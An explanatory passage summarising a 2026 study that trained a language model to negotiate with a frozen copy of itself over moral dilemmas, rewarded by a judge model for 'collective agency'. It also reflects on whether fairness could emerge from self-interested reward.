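*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself over 1,100 dilemmas. These ranged from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to how to handle a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. The two sides had opposing outlooks, such as keeping costs down and maximising quality, and the model being trained took on many such outlooks in turn.

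If the two sides agreed within seven turns, another language model scored the solution from 0 to 5 for how well it promoted "collective agency", a value that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Otherwise, the reward was zero. The trained model resolved conflicts substantially better than a version trained on the same value without negotiation, and it kept its general abilities.

This is closer to training an impartial observer than an earlier self. The reward is the same whichever side the model argues for, so the model gains nothing by favoring its own side, like foragers who each receive the sum of both utilities. The score also doesn't measure how much each side got, so a lopsided agreement could do as well as an even one if the judge liked it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues have shown that a model can learn to reach agreements when it is rewarded for a shared goal. It is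 still an open question whether a model rewarded only for its own share would learn to divide things fairly with a partner it meets repeatedly, when it is sometimes the lucky one and sometimes the unlucky one.
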